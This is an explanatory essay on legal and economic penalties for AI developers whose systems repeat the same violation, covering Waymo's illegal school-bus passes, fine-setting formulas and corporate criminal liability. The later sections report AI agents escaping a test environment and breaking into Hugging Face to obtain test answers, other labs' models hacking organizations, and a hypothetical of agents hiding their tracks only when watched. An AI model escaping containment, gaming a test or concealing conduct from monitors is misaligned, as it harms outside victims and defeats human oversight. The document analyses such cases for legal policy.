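# Liability for AI Developers Whose Systems Repeat the Same Violation

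## What a policy-level violation is

Liability law for AI developers determines when a company that builds an AI system must pay, or face some other penalty, for what the system does. It draws on older law developed for human offenders, whose violations vary with the person and the day. An AI system's violations vary much less. If it breaks a rule in one situation, it will tend to break it in every similar situation, in every copy, until its developer changes it. Lawmakers and courts therefore have to ask which penalties hold the developer responsible for the whole pattern, not only the few instances that are caught.

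### The Waymo school-bus case

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus) extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. The car crossed in front of the bus near the children getting off, then turned and drove down the other side, past the stop arm.

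The incident made the news, and on 17 October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation. The agency had only one incident on file, but it judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had very probably happened already, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

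The Atlanta report led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its bus cameras. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that no bus driver had reported a problem. By 20 November the district's lawyers had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, and they complained to Waymo in a letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). In one case the car drove on while a student was still in the road. Five of the passes came after 5 November, the day Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. The lawyers demanded that Waymo take its cars off the streets during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused.

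Four days later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Tanya Topka (2025), head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo filed one on 10 December and explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its engineers had designed the cars not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include buses. A software release dated 20 August, which went out broadly in mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users would do next. After that change, a car waiting behind or beside a school bus would sometimes classify itself as obstructing the bus and move off to clear the path. Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall.

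Waymo's vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally, and the district had counted 24 cases by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Two or three of those followed a four-hour test in December, for which the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the November 2025 fix, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

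The public numbers don't show that majority. Austin's first 19 passes all date from 14 November 2025 or earlier, according to the videos described in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and the district had issued only 25 tickets by March. Atlanta's schools recorded six more passes. Even if all six came after the fix, the later incidents would still be the minority. NHTSA must be using a different set of incidents, presumably including ones that Waymo reported. Outsiders cannot check this because the agency marked the manufacturer's count and the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) pointed out.

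None of the illegal passes Waymo traced to the August fault led to a collision. In a statement printed in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians was a twelfth of the human rate. The company also believed that, after the update, its cars did better around school buses than people do. Human drivers set a low standard there, since Austin's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo told reporters in November 2026 that it had received no school-bus citations since March. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those months include the summer holidays and a citation requires a camera or a witness. The safety record is a good reason to keep the cars on the road, but it does not explain why they kept breaking one particular rule after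 Waymo said it had repaired them.

### Policy, and how it differs from a lapse

In AI research, a system's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Engineers may program the rule or training may produce it, and all copies of one version share it. A *policy-level violation* is a breach of law that results from the policy, so it recurs whenever the situation does, until someone changes the policy.

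The law describes "the situation" coarsely, as a stopped bus with its lights flashing, while the software receives much finer detail, such as distances, angles and a prediction of where the bus is about to go. A car with a faulty policy may therefore wait properly for most buses and pass a few, which looks like random carelessness to an observer. Suppose the cars pass illegally in a fraction *p* of their encounters with stopped buses, and the fleet has *n* such encounters a week. The expected number of violations is then *n* × *p* a week. A repair lowers *p*, but a larger fleet has more encounters. If encounters grew in proportion to the fleet, the fivefold expansion that Waymo reportedly plans would produce five times as many violations from an unchanged policy. A period without violations proves little by itself. A run of *n* independent encounters without a violation establishes, at the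 usual 95% confidence, only that *p* is below about 3/*n*, and *n* cannot be determined from a count of tickets.

When a Waymo car passes a school bus, the violation is evidence about the whole fleet, whereas a human driver's violation is evidence about only that driver. NHTSA's investigators could therefore infer from a single Atlanta video that there were incidents they had not seen. On the recall form, Waymo estimated that 100 percent of the vehicles had the defect. Other violations follow the same pattern. A single parking habit accounted for 64 of the 83 tickets Waymo's cars received in Austin (Carscoops, *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*, 2026). At the end of November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some of them had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important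 Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

Correcting violations also works differently for robotaxis than for human drivers, who improve one at a time. Illegal passes in Austin fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to their present level after the district put cameras on its buses, and the district's transport director credits a drop in repeat offenders. Waymo paid each of its tickets on time, Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026), but the violations continued: "The Waymos were not learning." Paying a ticket doesn't change the software. Only the developer's engineers can do that, and their change can reach every car in under two weeks, as it did that November.

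One repair can end a policy-level violation, but only if it removes the actual cause, and there may be several. Waymo tied only 12 citations to the August fault, while Austin alone had counted 19 passes, so some of those passes probably had another cause that the November correction was not meant to fix.

The developer also holds the logs. On 22 September, three days before the first related citation, Waymo's monitoring detected the first event that the company later traced to the fault. The school district learned of its problem only because a news story prompted it to review old video, which it had only because all 519 of its buses carry cameras. In a town without bus cameras, the same cars could have passed as many buses and left no public record. A human driver and the police are in roughly equal positions because neither keeps a complete record.

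### Hard cases: a wrong answer from Michigan and a rolling stop

An incident on 12 January 2026 fits the definition less well. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates accidents, described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car in Austin came upon a school bus with its stop arms out and was the first vehicle to stop. Its software prompted a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human-driven vehicles also passed it, four of them before the Waymo car did.

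The worker's answer was a human error, but the system's policy includes what it does when it is uncertain, and here that was to ask a person and act on the reply. If nothing in the software checks the reply against what the cameras show, cars across the fleet will keep passing buses at whatever rate remote workers answer wrongly, until Waymo changes the procedure, the training or the software. On that reading, the exposure to such errors was a matter of policy. The investigators have not yet determined a probable cause, so it is not yet known how many of the later passes happened this way. If many did, a fix to the driving software alone would not have prevented them.

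In a contrasting case, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in January 2022 that were running a test version of its driver-assistance software, sold as Full Self-Driving. One feature let the car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if the driver had enabled it, the roads were slow, and the sensors detected no relevant traffic or pedestrians nearby. State laws require a full stop. Tesla's engineers had designed the feature to roll through stops, as many human drivers do, and the company disabled it with a software update after meetings with NHTSA. Tesla told the agency that it knew of no crashes.

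Tesla chose its violation. The school-bus fault was learned, in the broad sense that it emerged when a new prediction method interacted with an older feature, and nothing in the record suggests that anyone at Waymo wanted it. Both kinds of violation count as policy-level, and they recur equally reliably. A penalty for a chosen violation has to make the decision unprofitable, while a penalty for a learned one has to make the developer spend money looking for faults it does not yet know about and act quickly on what it finds.

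A fault that nobody chose can also become a choice over time, if the company discovers it and keeps operating the system anyway. Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus fault in October, and on 30 October the company decided to issue a correction. It chose to keep the cars in service during school hours while the correction went out, and related citations continued until 14 November.

### Who pays, and under what kind of law

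Economists say that a company *internalizes* a harm when it bears as its own cost the harm its activity does to others. Take an invented example. A repair costs a developer $1 million, and without it the system will do $3 million of damage to strangers. Society is better off with the repair. A developer that pays for none of the damage saves $1 million by doing nothing, while one that expects to pay for all of it saves $2 million by making the repair. Austin's tickets were $300 each, so 25 of them come to $7,500. It is hard to believe that a sum like that moved Waymo to do anything; publicity, NHTSA's questions and the company's own safety staff are likelier explanations. (How large a penalty must be depends on more than the harm, since some violations always escape notice.)

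A penalty's effect also depends on who receives it. The *developer* builds the system and can change its policy. The *deployer* uses it to provide a service, and the *user* gives it instructions or rides in it. In the school-bus case, Waymo is the developer, owner and operator, although riders in Austin and Atlanta book its cars through Uber. Austin mails its camera tickets to a vehicle's registered owner, which in this case was also the one company that could change the software. A Tesla belongs to its driver. A police officer who saw one roll through a stop sign would have ticketed a person who had, at most, left a setting on, and the ticket would have affected Tesla only if customers complained. Many AI products divide the roles further, with one company training a language model, another building a customer-service agent on it, and a member of the public typing the request.

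Legal penalties come in three kinds. Under civil law, an injured person can sue for money, chiefly as compensation, and must show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Under criminal law, the state prosecutes and must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. It must usually also prove a guilty state of mind, which is difficult when the conduct resulted from a training process. A person who is convicted can go to prison, and a company can be convicted and fined. Administrative penalties come from a public agency acting under a statute. The agency may impose fines, attach conditions to a permit or withdraw it, usually with a right of appeal to a court. Texas, for instance, requires driverless operators to have authorization from its motor vehicle department from the end of May 2026, and they must certify in writing that their vehicles can obey traffic law. These categories overlap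 because American statutes often use "civil penalty" for a fine that goes to the treasury and compensates nobody.

Legislators can choose among four main designs. *Fines per violation* charge the company a set amount for each breach, however the law counts breaches. *Licence suspension* stops the company from operating or selling until it meets conditions. A milder form only stops it from growing. *Officer liability* puts personal penalties on the managers responsible. *Strict liability* makes the company pay for the harm its system causes, whether or not the company took care. Under that rule alone, a developer owes nothing if its robotaxi passes a school bus and hits nobody.

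## How large the penalty must be

A driver who passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody and usually gets no ticket. The right fine depends on both the chance that the violation does harm and the chance that the authorities punish it. Jeremy Bentham had essentially worked this out in the eighteenth century, as Polinsky and Shavell (2008) note in *law, public enforcement of*. The subject then received little attention until Becker (1974) took it up in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. He assumed that offenders, like everyone else, compare what they gain from an act with what they are likely to lose. This assumption is debatable for burglars but more plausible for companies, which employ people to make such calculations.

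### From harm to fine

Let *n* now stand for the number of violations a faulty policy produces before anyone repairs it, and *h* for the average harm from each. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities punish any given violation, and *f* the fine. Society loses *hn*, while the company expects to pay *pfn*. The two sums are equal when *pf* = *h*, so the fine must be

*f* = *h*/*p*.

The deterrence multiplier is 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that an offender is held liable. Polinsky and Shavell explain that when the penalty equals the harm multiplied by 1/*p*, an offender goes ahead only if the gain exceeds the harm to others. When an AI system has learned a fault, the company decides how much to spend on finding and removing it.

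Suppose that a driverless car passing a stopped bus has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $5 million loss, which makes *h* $50. The fleet does it 10,000 times, police ticket 1% of the passes, and a ticket costs $200. The company can expect 100 tickets, or $20,000, for $500,000 of expected harm. The right fine is $50 divided by 0.01, or $5,000. Whether the company then pays for a repair that would end the passes depends on what the repair costs:

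| Cost of the repair | Net gain to society | Fine of $200 | Fine of $5,000 | Fine of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $485,000 | Repairs | Repairs | Repairs |
| $100,000 | $400,000 | Does not repair | Repairs | Repairs |
| $450,000 | $50,000 | Does not repair | Repairs | Repairs |
| $600,000 | −$100,000 | Does not repair | Does not repair | Repairs |

If the penalty is $200 per violation, the company turns down any repair that costs more than $20,000, including some that would save society hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the penalty is $10,000, the company expects to pay $1 million in penalties, so it spends $600,000 on a repair that prevents $500,000 of harm.

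The fine needs a few corrections even in this simple case. Issuing it costs the public money, and Polinsky and Shavell add that cost to the fine, so $40 of paperwork would raise a $5,000 fine to $5,040. If officials mistakenly clear a tenth of the guilty cars they examine and fine a tenth of the innocent ones, the fine loses a fifth of its deterrent effect, because violators sometimes escape it and obeying the law no longer fully protects a company. If the company must also pay damages to a child its car hits, those damages already cover part of *h*, and the fine should cover only the rest.

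The 1 in 100,000 risk is an invented figure, and the fine is proportional to it. At that risk, the roughly 7,000 illegal passes a year that Austin's cameras record, nearly all by human drivers, would produce one such accident about every fourteen years. If Waymo's cars posed the same risk, Austin's $300 ticket would already be high enough as long as the district ticketed at least one pass in six, which is quite possible when every bus carries a camera. Anyone who thinks $300 was far too little must therefore believe either that the risk is much greater than 1 in 100,000 or that no company should be allowed to pass school buses illegally, whatever fine it pays.

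Becker also concluded that a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more, because catching offenders costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing. A $50,000 fine with a 1 in 1,000 chance of punishment has the same expected payment as a $5,000 fine with a 1 in 100 chance. But offenders may be unable to pay very high fines, and Polinsky and Shavell show that such fines do harm of their own when offenders are risk-averse. For AI developers, it may make more sense to catch more violations and fine each one less, because their systems can keep records that make violations cheap to find.

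### When one discovery exposes the whole pattern

The formula *h*/*p* assumes that the authorities find violations one at a time. When a whole fleet runs on one policy, a single incident can lead investigators to the logs, and the logs to thousands of earlier incidents. Let *q* be the chance that somebody discovers the pattern, and *r* the share of past violations that the logs then prove. The company expects to pay *q* × *r* × *n* × *f*. Setting this equal to *hn* gives

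*f* = *h*/(*qr*).

If *q* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.8, the fine is $50 divided by their product, 0.4, or $125 per proven violation. When police caught one pass in a hundred, the fine needed was $5,000, which is 40 times as much.

The multiplier makes up for violations that go unpunished, and fewer go unpunished when there are records. The company's expected bill is $500,000 whether its violations are ticketed separately or discovered together. With separate tickets at $5,000, the company pays for about 100 of them, give or take 10, so it can budget for roughly half a million dollars. With shared discovery, it pays either $1 million for 8,000 proven passes or nothing. A large company can treat the two as equivalent, but a small one may not have $1 million.

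Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, gives an example of the same effect in which inspectors find one truck leaking chemicals and decide to examine every other truck the firm owns. He thought such cases were "probably not very common", but they should be normal among systems that share a policy.

Discovery is still far from automatic. If each pass had a 1% chance of bringing a ticket and every ticket led to a search of the logs, the chance of discovery would reach one half after only 69 passes. For it to take 10,000 passes, only about one ticket in 144 can lead to a search. Such a low rate is plausible, since Austin's school district reviewed its own bus video only after a news story from Atlanta. A rule requiring developers to search their logs after one confirmed violation would bring *q* close to 1 and reduce the fine in the example to $62.50. Such a rule would probably cost less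 than adding police, and it would avoid fines so large that courts hesitate to impose them.

A fixed fine also gives the developer a reason to make the pattern harder to find or prove. Suppose it keeps its logs for less time, and *r* falls from 0.8 to 0.2. With the fine still at $125, the expected payment drops from $500,000 to $125,000, saving the developer $375,000 without preventing a single pass. Lowering *q* has a similar effect. At a 10% chance of discovery and with full logs, the developer expects to pay $100,000. A court that knew *r* had fallen to 0.2 could remove the advantage by raising the fine to $500, but it would first have to know how many violations the missing logs contained. Higher fines strengthen the incentive to hide violations, since each one missing from the record saves the developer more.

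With software, unlike with human offences, there is a partial way around this problem. If the law requires developers to keep old versions, investigators can run the faulty one through a sample of recorded bus encounters, measure how often it passes the bus, and multiply that rate by the number of encounters in the fleet's mileage. This brings *r* close to 1 without a complete log, but it works only if the court accepts an estimate in place of a count and the simulated encounters resemble real ones. If the developer caused the gap in the evidence, the court could presume the highest number of violations that the mileage allows.

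### Repairs that also lower the odds of punishment

Craswell objects mainly that the multiplier is sufficient for good incentives but seldom necessary. A company decides whether to take a precaution by comparing what it expects to pay if it does and if it doesn't. If the precaution also lowers its chance of punishment, the difference may be large enough to create good incentives without a multiplier.

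In his example, a firm runs a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. Changing its operations would cut the damage to $5 million, an expected benefit of $10,000. Courts hold careless firms liable for a quarter of such leaks and careful firms for a tenth. Under ordinary compensation, a careless firm therefore expects to pay $15,000 and a careful one $5,000. Taking care saves the firm $10,000, which equals the benefit to society, even though the firm usually escapes liability. If the law multiplies every award by four, taking care saves the firm $40,000, so it will spend far more on precautions than they are worth.

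This objection has little force for ordinary camera tickets. The camera catches a pass or misses it, however careful the company is, and a ticket follows more or less automatically. Craswell accepts the traditional formula in such cases. The objection is stronger for shared discovery, because a fleet with fewer violations is also less likely to attract an investigation. With the same $125 fine, suppose a repair halves the passes from 10,000 to 5,000, a gain to society of $250,000. If each pass has the same small chance of setting off an investigation, the chance of discovery falls from 50% to about 29%. The company's expected payment then falls from $500,000 to about $146,000, so it would pay up to $354,000 for a repair worth $250,000 to society.

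A repair that ends the pattern does not cause this distortion, because the expected payment falls from $500,000 to zero and the harm also falls to zero. Craswell's objection therefore applies only to partial repairs of shared policies, which makes it less serious if one correction can remove a fault. But the passes in Austin continued after Waymo's November correction, so developers may not know whether a repair is complete.

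Courts could avoid the distortion by recalculating the multiplier for each company. The half-repaired fleet would then pay about $213 for each proven pass instead of $125, and its expected payment would be exactly $250,000. But the company that took more care would pay the higher fine per violation, which Craswell concedes may look unjust. The parties could also litigate the size of the multiplier. In another of his examples, a defendant that did $5 million of damage persuades the court that its chance of punishment was 25% rather than 20%. The multiplier drops from five to four, and the defendant saves $5 million, as much as it would save by winning the case under a rule with no multiplier. A fixed fine per proven violation, with a strict duty to keep records, looks like the better rule for AI developers, even though it rewards some partial repairs too much.

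### When enforcement depends on victims

Unlike public fines, damages depend on victims suing, and their decision to sue depends on how much they stand to win. Hylton and Miceli (2002), in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?*, point out that raising damages to make up for victims who don't sue can therefore make the injurer pay too much. If one victim in ten sues and the award is raised tenfold to compensate, all ten may sue, and the injurer then pays ten times the harm. Using RAND Corporation data, they estimated that the multiplier for American injury law as a whole should be about two. They call the estimate preliminary, and it covers mostly familiar accidents, half of them on the road.

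Their second objection is that lawsuits use up resources. In their example, a $20 precaution lowers the chance of a $100 injury from 75% to 25%, and a lawsuit costs each side $61. If victims cannot sue, the injurer takes no precaution and society loses $75 on average. If victims can sue, the injurer takes the precaution, and society's average loss is $75.50, made up of $20 for the precaution, $25 in remaining injuries and $30.50 in legal costs. The lawsuits prevent much of the harm but still leave society 50 cents worse off. In such a case, the multiplier that minimizes total costs is below one and low enough that victims don't sue.

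The result depends heavily on the $61. People harmed by the same policy need much the same evidence about which version was running and what it does in the situation that hurt them. If the first case established those facts and later suits cost each side $10, the total with lawsuits would fall to $50, well below the $75 without them. Hylton and Miceli also assume that victims know who injured them, which is true of somebody hit by a robotaxi. But a job applicant wrongly rejected by a screening program may not know that software made the decision, let alone that it made the same mistake about thousands of others. A multiplier of two is probably too small for harms of that sort.

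### Charging for the harm or removing the gain

A penalty can also be based on what the violator gained. The US Clean Air Act, for example, has a penalty at least as large as the money a polluter saves by delaying compliance. The chance of escape matters here too, because if the authorities catch one offender in four and take away only the gain from those they catch, breaking the law is still profitable on average.

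Suppose the school-bus repair costs $100,000, so a company gains that much by skipping it. A gain-based penalty needs an expected value just above $100,000, while a harm-based one needs $500,000. Either would lead the company to make the repair if the regulator's figures were right. If the regulator underestimates both by a fifth, the company expects to pay $400,000 under the harm-based penalty and still makes the repair. Under the gain-based penalty it expects to pay $80,000, so it leaves the fault unrepaired and society suffers the full $500,000 of harm. A gain-based penalty can also be too high. If the repair cost $600,000, the penalty would force the company to spend that much to prevent $500,000 of harm.

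For policy-level violations, harm is generally a better starting point for setting the penalty than the developer's gain, which is especially hard to measure when the fault is learned. Waymo made no money when its cars illegally passed school buses. At most it saved the cost of tests that might have revealed the problem, and nobody can say with confidence which tests those were. Tesla's rolling stop was deliberate, but the gain was whatever a smoother ride added to the product's appeal, which is also hard to measure.

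The exception is conduct that society never wants. Becker called a fine the price of an offence, which makes sense when some violations do more good than harm. An ambulance company, for example, might rationally accept parking fines. But Becker's analysis implies that if an offence always does more harm than good, and enforcement costs nothing, the penalty should be high enough to eliminate it. Some gains from an offence may not deserve to count at all, and Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, observe that excluding them would call for stronger and possibly complete deterrence. Fraud is the obvious example, since the offender gains only what the victim loses.

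When the law forbids conduct outright, the exact size of the penalty matters much less. It must exceed the gain from the violation after allowing for the chance of escaping punishment. It can safely go higher only if those who behave properly run no risk of it, a condition Craswell takes from the legal economist Robert Cooter. The developer of a learned policy cannot eliminate that risk for every violation, because it cannot guarantee that its cars will never pass a bus. An enormous penalty for each pass would fall on careful developers too, and some would respond by testing far more than is useful or by leaving the market.

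A developer can, however, guarantee that it will not keep a fault in service once it knows about it. If no repair is ready, it can take the cars off the road during school hours. The law could therefore charge *h*/*p* or *h*/(*qr*) for violations from a fault the developer has not yet found, which gives it a reason to look. Once the developer knows about the fault, the law could allow a short period for repair and then forbid it to keep operating with the fault. In the school-bus case, the legal boundary would fall somewhere in the weeks between Waymo's diagnosis and the last related citation, depending on how long a safe correction takes. A developer might also avoid the prohibition by not investigating too closely, so the fine for undiscovered faults has to be large enough to deter this.

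### Fines that are too high

Setting a fine above the right level as a margin of safety can do harm. Diamond shows in *Integrating Punishment and Efficiency Concerns in Punitive Damages for Reckless Disregard* (1997) that if a company already bears the whole social cost of what it does, any extra penalty makes the outcome less efficient. Exxon paid for that research, but Calandrillo, who had contributed to a court brief in favour of punitive damages against Exxon over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, warns of the same danger in *Penalizing Punitive Damages* (2010). He argues that excessive awards raise prices, so people buy less of the product than would be best for society.

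Punitive damages are sums that American courts award on top of compensation, usually for outrageous conduct. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They allow that malicious acts may need a separate penalty to take away illicit gains. Under their rule, a company whose system has learned a fault should pay the multiplier even though nobody there meant harm, and public anger about children in the road does not justify a larger penalty. American courts instead look chiefly at how reprehensible the conduct was, and the Constitution limits the size of the award.

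Over-deterrence matters most when a system breaks some rules but is safer than the people it replaces. Suppose a robotaxi fleet's crashes do $1 million of harm a year, and human drivers on the same trips would do $4 million. The robotaxis also repeatedly pass school buses, which adds $500,000 of harm a year and can't yet be fixed. After paying for its crashes, the company earns $800,000 a year. If it also expects to pay the correct $500,000 in fines, it stays in business. If the fines are twice as high, it loses money and closes. Its passengers go back to human drivers, and annual harm rises from $1.5 million to $4 million.

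Even a correct fine could lead the company to withdraw its fleet. If the company earned only $400,000, it could not afford $500,000 in fines, even though its cars prevent a net $2.5 million of harm. This can happen because the company must pay for the harm it causes without being paid for the harm it prevents. Diamond argues more generally that over-deterrence is a greater concern when an activity benefits outsiders in ways the market does not reward. Judging by Waymo's own figure for pedestrian injuries, such benefits could be large.

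Cancelling the school-bus fines would be a mistake. A company that pays nothing for its illegal passes has no financial reason to make the $100,000 repair once it becomes available, and society goes on losing $500,000 a year. It is better to reward safety separately, for example with a per-mile tax credit that does not shrink when the company repairs the fault. The credit helps keep the fleet on the road while the fine still makes each illegal pass expensive.

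The penalty should also take into account the fines that human drivers pay. If a person pays $300 for passing a school bus and a robotaxi company pays $5,000 for the same act on a street with the same cameras, the difference encourages passengers to choose the human driver. The formula justifies a higher fine for the company only if its violation does more harm or is more likely to go unpunished. Good logs make the company's violations less likely to go unpunished, so it should pay less per violation than a human driver, but pay for far more of its violations.

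## Holding a company guilty when no employee did wrong

Even a fine of the right size will not deter a company if the law cannot hold it responsible for the violation. Traffic tickets don't have this problem in Austin, because the city mails them to the vehicle's owner regardless of who or what was driving. But serious crimes usually require a person who did the act and had a guilty state of mind, and an AI system can do the same damage without any employee ordering or wanting it.

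### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could hack. The models had reduced refusals and ran without the filters that normally block high-risk activity. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got out of the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites an outside investigation that put the number of agents involved at about 700.

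Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock on the response, and the company advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution (Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The agents also got into four accounts on other services. Hugging Face did not sue. TechSpot reported that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and asked for full records of what the models had done and for computing power to build defences. Slabe considers this response rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry, and adds that outsiders can't tell whether it recovered its losses privately. A system of damages depends on victims suing, and Hugging Face did not sue even though it knew exactly who had harmed it.

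Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded an account from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The attorneys general wrote in their letter that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (quoted in City & State PA, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August. California sued on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

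These are all civil measures, and consumer-protection law fits this case poorly because it mostly governs what companies sell and what they tell the public. This was an internal test, partly of a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. California therefore relies heavily on OpenAI's public assurances that it tested its models under strict control. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

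### Why the hacking law does not clearly apply

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would make them read like an indictment that contained the defendant's confession. The obvious charge would come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. But prosecutors must show that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to that statute as it stands (Johnson, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026).

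In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, are more optimistic about a prosecution. They point to a clause covering anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. They argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a restricted link to the outside could be reckless. But recklessness in this clause applies to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Their two precedents don't resolve this problem, because both involved deliberate acts. Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread through university and military computers in 1988, released it so that it would spread. Porsche deliberately sent out a software update that was faulty. Cohen and her colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an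 AI system causes the intrusion.

Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI tool helps people navigate websites, and the court held that on those facts the user, not the tool, accessed Amazon's site. Lawyers writing about the decision thought it might matter whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the other company's servers (Ropes & Gray, 2026). OpenAI's test had no outside user, so the same reasoning would probably attribute the access to OpenAI, but it would not establish intent.

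Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks repetition could supply the missing intent, because only the first company whose agents did this could say it didn't know they were capable of it. He has a point about knowledge of the risk, and by autumn there had been plenty of warnings. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, a rival developer, had searched its own test records and found that its models had broken into three organizations, two of which had not noticed. But a haulage company knows that a few of its thousands of deliveries will end in a crash, and it doesn't intend any of the crashes. With repeated incidents, an accident fairly quickly becomes recklessness, but repetition alone doesn't make it intentional access to a particular company's computers.

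Civil liability is easier to establish than criminal liability. Lawyers expect victims' suits to depend on negligence, and frequent incidents would make the next one easier to call foreseeable (Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*). California's AB 316 also prevents a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own, though a prosecutor would still have to prove a guilty mind. In September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology cited the statute in a suit asking a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from unauthorized access. The suit doesn't seek damages, and OpenAI called it "completely without merit" (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

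### How a company commits a crime

American courts convict companies under *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". If an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and for the company's benefit, the company is guilty too, however good its safeguards were. English law is narrower, although Parliament has recently widened it. It requires the offender to be a senior manager acting within the scope of their authority. If a junior trader rigs a price to help the bank, an American bank could be guilty on that basis, but an English bank would not be unless a senior manager was also involved.

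Both rules pass guilt from a person to a company, so a person must first be guilty. The engineers who set up OpenAI's test may have been careless, but no one has shown that any of them committed a crime for which the company could be held guilty. Software is not an employee or a senior manager, and repeating the same act does not make it one.

### Counting the algorithm as an employee

In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, proposes that a company "employs" an algorithm if the company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. What the algorithm does would then count as the company's conduct, just as a human employee's actions would. For crimes that require a state of mind, courts would infer one from patterns of harmful conduct.

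The control test makes more sense if control means being able to train the system, run it and shut it down. OpenAI could do all of these, and it deactivated the prototype after the incident. If the test required control at the moment of the violation, the company whose agents had escaped most completely would have the best defence. The benefit requirement raises a similar problem. It is hard to see what OpenAI gained from the break-in, because the agents were cheating on OpenAI's own test and spoiled the measurement the company wanted. Waymo likewise gained nothing when its cars passed school buses. The proposal covers these cases only if benefiting from the system in general is enough.

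Slabe worries mainly that the pattern may be hard to prove, because investigations of frontier systems are complicated and expensive. This is less of an obstacle for a policy-level violation if the developer has kept the faulty version for investigators to rerun.

The harder problem is proving that a pattern of violations was purposeful, because a defect can also cause the same violation repeatedly. The school-bus fault recurred, but nothing about the recurrence suggests that the cars aimed to break the law. To show purpose, investigators have to change the circumstances and see whether the conduct changes with them. In a hypothetical experiment, agents attempt a test 1,000 times while the answers are on a server they are forbidden to access, and they break in 80 times. In another 1,000 attempts, they are given the answers openly and never break in. The difference is good evidence that they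 break in to get the answers. If they also hide their tracks only when somebody is monitoring them, that looks like concealment, which courts already treat as a sign of guilt in people.

### Judging the AI as if it were a person

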